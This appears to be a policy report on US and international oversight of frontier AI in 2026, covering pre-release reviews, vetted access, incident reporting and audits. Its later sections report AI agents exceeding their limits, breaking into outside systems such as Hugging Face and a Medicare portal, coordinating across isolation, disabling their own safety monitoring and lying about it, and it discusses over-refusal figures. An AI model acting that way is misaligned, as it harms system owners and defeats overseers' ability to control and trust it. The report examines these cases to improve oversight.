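The government first asked a company to limit a launch in advance in June 2026, before the framework existed. The company was OpenAI, which had been showing officials its new model, GPT-5.6, for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. A source said they acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who, Axios reported, wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

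OpenAI considered the danger less serious. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the model's three versions, was better at helping people find and repair flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. The company also assessed Sol as below "critical", the highest level of hacking risk in its safety framework.

On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Accounts of the government's part in choosing them differ. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants with the government, which could mean that it merely sent officials a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) said the government had approved them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which drew on a report of Altman's message to his staff, described case-by-case approval under criteria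 that remained unclear. The reports of approval are more convincing, because Axios also learned that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but had not expected officials to have to approve each customer.

The limit applied to all three versions, including the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with its earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price, so customers waiting for Terra mainly missed out on a lower price. One could argue for holding back even a cheap version because a low price lets an attacker make many more attempts, but the administration did not make this argument publicly. The approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. These versions were more useful for security work.

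OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the limit a short-term step towards a wider release and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". That night OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Reports of the decision mention no flaws found in the extra tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer or only reassured officials.

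### Restricting a capability by user

A developer can also release a model to everyone and restrict only its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI took this approach with its next major model, Astra, which it judged to have reached the "critical" level. The company said on 1 September that it would release Astra broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Customers who wanted the model for ordinary work did not have to wait for the government to approve security teams at companies such as banks.

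To choose its first users, a developer has to know who they are. Ordinary account records, such as an email address and a payment card, are often not enough, as Anthropic found in June when it could not reliably check its customers' nationalities. A developer can also ask for an identity document, confirm where the person works and find out what the work involves. A security tester might show a contract with the company whose network she will test, and a biologist might show proof of a university post and a biosafety committee's approval.

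Users who pass these checks can join a vetted-access programme, in which the model answers requests it would refuse from anyone else. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has three tiers, so users can get only the access their job requires. The same approach could work in biology. A laboratory that designs vaccines might get detailed answers about one family of viruses, while the filters for other dangerous subjects stay on.

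The developer sets stricter limits for everyone else. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, checks each request and draft answer for signs of a dangerous task. It can block the exchange or, as with Anthropic's Fable models, send the user a more restricted response.

The developer also has to monitor what people do over time. Someone who wants help with a forbidden task may divide it into twenty innocent-looking questions, and a filter that examines each message separately may allow them all. Reviewing the account's full history is more likely to reveal the pattern. OpenAI said it had strengthened GPT-5.6's protections against repeated misuse as well as against individual requests. Vetted users need monitoring too, because an identity check doesn't show what someone will do, and criminals can steal or buy an approved account.

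When few users are malicious, even an accurate filter mostly stops innocent people. Suppose a model receives a million security questions, 1,000 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' questions and wrongly stops 1% of the others would block 990 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91% of the blocked requests would be harmless. Vetting exempts many legitimate users from the strict filter, so the developer can keep the filter strict without blocking as much professional work.

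Developers are still trying to balance preventing misuse with allowing legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Anthropic announced that its updated models would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, after customers complained that the earlier ones refused too much. The reduction helps doctors and researchers, but its effect on safety also depends on how many dangerous requests the new filters miss.

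### Who has to wait

The organisations with the greatest need for a new model are not always among its first users. The roughly 20 companies in the GPT-5.6 preview had 13 days to look for flaws in their own systems with the model before their competitors could. A small security firm outside the group might lose a customer to one inside it through no fault of its own. Foreign companies had the same problem, and an attacker in a third country could target a company whether or not it had American approval to use the model.

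Giving a model to a few large organisations first can still help many others. If the maker of a widely used operating system finds and repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update is safer. Anthropic used this reasoning when it chose companies that maintain critical software as the first users of Mythos Preview. But this does little for a hospital that uses a booking system a local contractor wrote years ago, because nobody else will examine that program. The June order promises help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Officials could strengthen this promise by reserving some places among the trusted partners for such organisations, or for security firms that work for them.

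Small AI developers are at a disadvantage too. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the framework. Companies that have not seen the rules cannot prepare for them, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that they would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in without knowing the terms.

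### What a review costs in time

A review that delays a closed model's release uses up part of closed models' lead over open-weight ones, which was about three months in December 2026 by the measurement described earlier. The White House and the developers reportedly disagreed over how long the review should be. The website Tech Jacks Solutions said that the May draft of the order proposed a mandatory 90-day review and that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for 14 days. The White House did not confirm either figure.

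| Length of review | Share of a 93-day general lead | Share of a 6.5-month lead in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (developers' reported request) | 15% | 7% |
| 30 days (signed order) | 32% | 15% |
| 90 days (May draft) | 97% | 45% |

The 90-day review would have used up almost all of the general lead. The hacking lead is the better guide for an order about hacking, and the same review would have left defenders about three and a half months of that lead.

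These shares assume that the review delays the launch by its full length. A developer that would have spent the month on its own final tests loses no time by letting officials test at the same time. OpenAI seems to have saved time this way with GPT-5.6, because officials had had the model for a month by the time the company was ready to launch. Altman said the company had planned open access for 26 June, so its customers waited an extra 13 days, or 14% of the general lead. The White House's preference for nearly finished models makes such overlap harder to arrange.

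A short review also limits what officials can learn. An automated hacking test may take hours, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of biological uplift ran for eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. Thirty days is therefore reasonable for the hacking tests in the order but far too short for a similar trial in biology. If officials later add biological weapons to the review, they will have to rely on quicker tests, start testing an early version of the model or ask developers to wait longer. A longer wait might be easier to justify in biology, where defenders also need much more time to prepare.

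### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

Critics call the new arrangement de facto licensing because, in their view, developers do not release a powerful model without the government's approval, even though no law requires it. Adam Conner made the most detailed case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published after the White House completed its framework. He argues that, without explicit authority from Congress, the president now controls the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

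Conner's argument depends on the government having leverage over developers. OpenAI accepted a limited launch, which Altman called "bad news", two weeks after the Commerce Department's export order forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Conner believes OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and that every other developer will treat the order as an implied threat.

Conner thinks secrecy makes this leverage more dangerous because outsiders cannot detect favouritism. He imagines officials secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while allowing that of a competitor, perhaps one in which his family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. Conner does not allege that any of this has happened.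 He also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

After reports that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the clause in the order that rules out mandatory licensing, and said that all tests and meetings were voluntary. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position.

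Some of the evidence supports the administration. OpenAI began working with officials on GPT-5.6 before the export order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot explain why it started. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to take part. A source told Axios that they wanted to be in the government's "good graces", which could mean anything from winning contracts to avoiding punishment. A limited launch does not prove that officials demanded one, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative.

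The limit on GPT-5.6 was different because OpenAI wanted to launch openly and said so, but still waited. The official's statement is correct about the law, but the company acted as if it needed permission, which fits Conner's description.

It is harder to tell how far the practice extends. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though he approved of it as proactive. If he is right, the White House's statement in July no longer describes what happens. But he did not name the models or say whether officials refused permission or developers agreed to requests. If a developer declined a review and released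 a powerful model anyway, and officials did nothing, participation would look much more voluntary.

Developers mostly worry about delay, because they compete with one another and with increasingly capable Chinese open-weight models, and a company that waits while a rival launches may lose customers permanently. Altman told his staff that the GPT-5.6 arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". Even a company that dislikes review could plan around a fixed limit of 30 days more easily than around a series of private negotiations. The order specifies 30 days, but the GPT-5.6 case shows that officials may ask for more time after they have had a month.

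According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, the question of who may use these models is moving quietly out of open politics and into national security. For an ally such as Britain, access to an important commercial technology may then depend on decisions that its own companies and voters cannot see.

Publishing the framework would answer some of these objections with little risk to security. A coalition from the left and the right has called for publication, and several senators have written to the administration with questions. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that some details of the benchmark should stay secret, but argues that the government could still state which kinds of ability trigger a review, how strong the evidence must be and how the NSA's director reaches a decision. A developer should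 be able to predict whether a model will be reviewed before it finishes training it. The criteria for trusted partners could also be public, since knowing why a bank qualified would not help anyone attack it.

More than two months after the White House meeting, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed unknowns that included which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

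### Limiting findings as well as models

In late 2026 the NSA also began to restrict what developers do with their own unreleased models. The dispute is about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments, passwords and private messages secret. Encryption depends on problems that nobody can solve in a practical time without the key. Someone who finds a much faster method could read messages that people had thought safe.

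Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the government. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. NIST designed those standards to withstand future quantum computers, and they rely on different mathematics. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken the encryption in use but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

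The NSA asked the companies to pause their AI code-breaking research. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Anthropic has held back this research since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause. It says that Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

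According to Reuters' sources, the NSA is considering going further. The proposals would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant findings, and limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. As with model reviews, companies know what officials want but not what would happen if they refused.

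A discovery is harder to contain than a model. OpenAI can keep GPT-5.6 on its own computers and close a user's account, but a mathematical method may fit into a few pages or one researcher's memory, and no government can recall it once someone publishes it. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal unpublished work and build on it.

Secrecy is more valuable here than for an ordinary software flaw because the repair takes longer. A company can often fix a program within days, but to replace its encryption it has to find and change every system that uses the old method. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many banks and government agencies have older and more complicated systems. Each month that attackers don't learn how to break the old encryption gives these organisations more time to replace it.

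But the two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that other capable researchers could do the same. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause also does not protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already recorded and may decrypt later. To protect those messages, people needed to know early that the old encryption was weakening.

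The case for controlling the details of an attack is therefore stronger than the case for stopping the work. Researchers can warn the public that a method is weak, as the NSA did on 2 December, without explaining how to break it. Limits on ordinary customers are also fairly easy to defend, and the developers are already introducing them. The clearance requirement would be much more intrusive. Governments commonly require clearances for sensitive official work, but Reuters noted that they have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Because US clearances normally go only to citizens, the rule could exclude many of the people best able to find and repair weaknesses. In the 1990s the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs and eventually failed.

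Although Altman had objected to the limits on GPT-5.6, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But the NSA both breaks codes and protects the government's own networks. If it sees every finding first, it will sometimes have to choose between warning the public and using the weakness to read an adversary's messages. According to VandeHei, its public warning in December came sooner than even the companies expected, but the reported proposals set no deadline for the next one.

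## Supervising the developer: controls, audits and incident reports

A pre-release review covers one model for a few weeks, but much can go wrong at other times, while a developer's staff are training a model, testing it or using it inside the company. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer could use. Governments have therefore begun to supervise how developers manage their models from day to day. Under most of the new rules, the developer writes its own safety policies and other people check whether it follows them.

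*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why California chose this approach. Developers have much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be wrong, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks. California therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards, and gives officials some power to check it.

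### The chain of supervision

Supervision starts with the developer's safety framework. If the developer commits in it that, before any release, a filter will block at least 99% of dangerous questions about viruses in the company's tests, outsiders can check that commitment. They could not check a commitment to take "appropriate measures". The developer should keep every version of the framework, with the date and reason for each change, so that nobody can quietly lower the figure after a bad result.

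Internal controls are the daily work of keeping such promises. Staff run the tests, maintain the filter, limit who can reach the weights and watch what AI agents do. They should keep test results, logs of the models' actions, and a record of each alert and how it was handled. The logs are especially important because nobody can reconstruct an agent's actions months later without them.

A separate team inside the company then checks the controls. It might test the filter with a thousand dangerous questions of its own and find that the filter blocks only 94% of them. The team is useful only if it reports to someone other than the manager whose launch it may delay. It should produce a list of faults that gives, for each one, the person responsible, a repair date and proof that the repair worked.

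An outside auditor repeats some of this work and looks for what the internal team missed. The audit report should list the records and staff the auditor asked to see and any that the company withheld. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether the auditor found few problems because the company is healthy or because the inspection was shallow. The company's board receives the findings and can overrule managers who want to launch anyway. The board's minutes should record what the directors knew, when they knew it and what they decided. The company also reports serious events to government, stating when each event happened and when staff found out.

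Large banks work in much the same way, with risk staff, internal auditors, outside auditors and a board committee. Unlike most frontier developers, they also have government examiners who can demand to see their records.

### The White House accord, layer by layer

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, are not among them. The accord has one page of text and one of signatures, and it describes four layers of control.

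The first layer is internal controls. Under the reported terms, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is broader than the June order, which counts only hacking ability. But the reported terms do not specify how much help with a pathogen is too much, or what a developer should do when a model gives that much help, so two companies could respond quite differently to the same worrying test result and both claim to have kept the accord.

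In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes the problems it finds. In the third, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working. An auditor examines a company's records and procedures, but an evaluator usually tests a model. A developer might therefore argue that it had met this commitment by hiring specialists to test its newest model, even if no outsider had ever read its incident log.

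The last layer is an independent committee of the board, which oversees the internal teams, receives reports from them and from the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes faults. Its power will vary by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholders' votes, so he could remove directors who block a launch he wants.

The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Published accounts also mention no deadline for the first audit and no duty to publish the results, so the public might never know if one of the six companies still had no auditor a year later. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law.

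### The case for the accord and the case against

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that he told reporters it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw it as a step towards an industry standard and in many ways a positive one, but added that other questions remained unanswered.

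Speed is a good argument for the accord. Congress has been unable to agree on a law, but the six companies can hire auditors and set up board committees without waiting for one. They can also apply the same controls wherever they operate, whereas a state legislature has limited reach.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" between developers would reduce the risks. In his view, competition pushes developers into unsafe decisions while the public bears the consequences. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI staff had already raised the problem.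 A board committee might have given them a second hearing, but under the accord the directors could also have ignored them without anyone outside the company finding out.

Even the accord's supporters disagree about how much it settles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and in November he published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of the dangers he described depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks wrong, and the accord relies entirely on their willingness.

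### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have made parts of this system of controls, audits and incident reports compulsory. Their laws follow the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards and its internal governance. It must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days (AI Safety Newsletter, *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). The framework must also describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models and responds to incidents, according to Brookings. A transparency report must accompany each new frontier model, and large developers must use it to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe what outsiders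 contributed. They can include this information in the system card they would have published anyway, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

Large developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. If the company in the earlier example released its model with a filter that blocked only 94% of dangerous questions, it would break the law, even though it chose the 99% figure itself. This rule constrains a company less if its framework promises little. Ziosi and colleagues expect early choices, including how detailed a framework must be, to shape California's system for years.

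SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot check whether a company's private assessments match its public ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires similar quarterly summaries and adds a compulsory outside audit. Each year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it is complying with the law, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report and give officials the report itself if they ask.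 The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). After an accident, investigators could use the report to check whether an auditor had warned the company.

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, though New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). No state yet requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

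| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full version to officials; summary published if needed |
| Outside check | Developer describes any it uses | No compulsory annual audit | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside model evaluators, with exceptions |
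| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Companies could eventually satisfy parts of the Illinois law by following federal rules. State officials have to list any federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict as the state law on incident reports, risk reduction or outside audits. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it imposes no obligations.

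### The European, British and Chinese approaches

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

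The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out specific steps for meeting these broad duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

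A signatory to the Code gives the Commission's AI Office its full safety framework and, before putting a model on the market, a report on that model's risks and safeguards. The signatory must normally also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators. European officials therefore see more of the evidence behind a release than California's do. Unlike Illinois, the Code does not require a yearly outside audit of the whole company.

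The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the kind of harm. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting in stages works better than a single deadline because a company can give a warning early and explain the causes once it understands them.

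Britain has relied on cooperation. AISI tests models with their developers' consent and has no statutory power to demand a company's incident log. China relies more on approval before launch. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion, and much of what officials check is political content. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have also had to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. That duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, so it would help officials learn of a break-in even if the AI developer didn't report it.

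### One misuse incident under the state laws

Suppose that in early 2027, when all three state laws are in force, criminals use a frontier model to attack a group of hospitals and lock their files. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer's monitoring staff notice that the malware in the news matches code the model wrote for one customer.

The developer first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. California's definition covers four kinds of event:

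- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Misuse mostly falls under the second, which concerns catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

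The hospital attack could easily fall outside the reporting rules. If the criminals directed it themselves and used the model only to write the code, the developer would probably have no duty to report it, however many patients died. The same is probably true of an attack that an AI agent ran by itself if it killed only three people and cost $40 million. The law firm MS Law Group describes the Illinois triggers more broadly, as unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, or any incident that signals a materially greater catastrophic risk. But Illinois took most of its definitions from California, so the same limits may apply there.

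Now suppose that an agent ran the attack with little supervision and the damage passed $1 billion. In Illinois, the developer has 72 hours to report the incident, starting when it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If the match on Monday morning is enough for that belief, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March to tell the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. New York also allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, until 16 March. If patients are still in imminent danger, California and Illinois require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

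The difference in triggers can matter more than the difference in deadlines. In California, the 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Suppose the company's investigators need until 22 March to prove that its model wrote the malware. The company could argue that it discovered the incident only then and report on 6 April, more than a month after its staff first noticed the match. That argument would be much harder in Illinois, because the staff's suspicion on 1 March might already amount to a reasonable belief.

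An incident report in California can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report is exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share it with the governor, legislators, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but none of these provisions requires the developer to tell the hospitals.

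Most malware written with AI will fall far below these thresholds. The public learns about such misuse largely from developers that choose to publish it, as Anthropic did with its 832 accounts. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Under the present definition, officials will hear about catastrophes but about few of the near misses that might help prevent them.

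### The incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The same controls, audits and reports are supposed to deal with both misuse and cases like these, in which the models did something nobody had asked for. Anthropic also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident.

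In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

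OpenAI had lost control of those agents in the ordinary sense. But under California's definition, loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, and nobody has reported any. The 15-day reporting period may therefore never have started for the year's best-known AI accident.

Two later cases come closer to the definition. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that on 20 October OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. An agent that deceives its developer about the developer's monitoring, outside any test, meets most of California's fourth condition. The condition also requires the episode to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it is unclear whether this one did. OpenAI thought the behaviour might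 be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

Under the law, the developer makes that judgement first. If it decides that the risk has not increased much, it files no report, and officials may never learn about the case. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, many of which it probably could have kept private, but it still chose when to publish them and how much to disclose.

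### How Australia found out about the Medicare breach

The Medicare breach shows how much those choices matter. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, had been researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It broke in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

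OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

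On 24 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Ministers described the data as not particularly sensitive and were more concerned that the agent had broken in without being asked. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

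OpenAI emailed Australia 83 days after the breach. For the first 54 days, nobody at the company seems to have noticed what the agent had done. OpenAI then took another 29 days to send the email. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second period. If each existing deadline had applied from 12 August and had required a report to Australia, the results would have been as follows.

| Deadline | Latest date for the report | Days saved |
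|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days (EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days (California) | 27 August | 14 |

None of these rules would have required that report. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. California's was, but the breach caused no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, and the agent did not deceive OpenAI, as far as is publicly known. Even a reportable breach would have gone to California officials, who had no duty to tell the Australian government. European officials might have treated a similar attack on a European government as a serious cybersecurity breach, but reports under the Code go to the EU's authorities. The Code was also written for models that companies sell in Europe, so it is unclear whether it covers a purely internal agent.

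The most helpful rule would have required developers to tell the owner of a computer system within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that a model had entered it without permission. This duty should apply regardless of damage, because the owner needs to fix the vulnerability even if the first intruder did no harm. Developers should also notify a national contact point that is staffed around the clock. If the September email had reached such a contact, Australia could have saved up to nine more days.

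Australia's experience also suggests that the first report needs technical detail. OpenAI's email described the weakness and offered a briefing, but the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until that briefing on 22 September. The short and plain statement that California requires would not have been enough, so the EU Code's series of updates is a better model.

A regulator would have to look at OpenAI's internal controls to shorten the 54 days the company took to notice the breach. OpenAI found the break-in by searching old records, so it had logs, but apparently no alarm for an agent attacking an outside website. If monitoring had caught the agent within a day and OpenAI had reported the breach within the next 72 hours, Australia would have known by 23 June. An auditor could test the monitoring by having an agent contact a forbidden dummy website and timing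 how long staff take to notice.

Australia's security agencies did not detect the intrusion before OpenAI reported it, and an inquiry is looking into why. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, which could include the notification duty that the American laws lack.

### When the auditor's client is the company

Outside audits are supposed to catch failures like this one, but the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports an embarrassing fault may lose next year's contract to a competitor known for gentler reports. Even without lying, an auditor can distort the results by testing fewer systems, accepting a manager's explanation or calling a serious fault a "recommendation".

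Illinois partly addresses the problem by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, so an auditor could not, for example, own shares in the company it inspects. But the developer still has to hire the auditor, and the fee alone can be enough to influence the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants developed such standards for company finances over many decades, but those for frontier AI are only starting to appear, so an auditor has considerable freedom to decide what counts as a pass.

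The United States tightened the rules for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor, and the auditor cannot sell the company most kinds of consulting. The lead partner must leave the account after five years, and a public board inspects the auditors' work. The accord's board committee could hire the auditor in the same way. AI developers could also agree not to buy safety advice from the firm that audits them, since that firm would then be judging its own advice.

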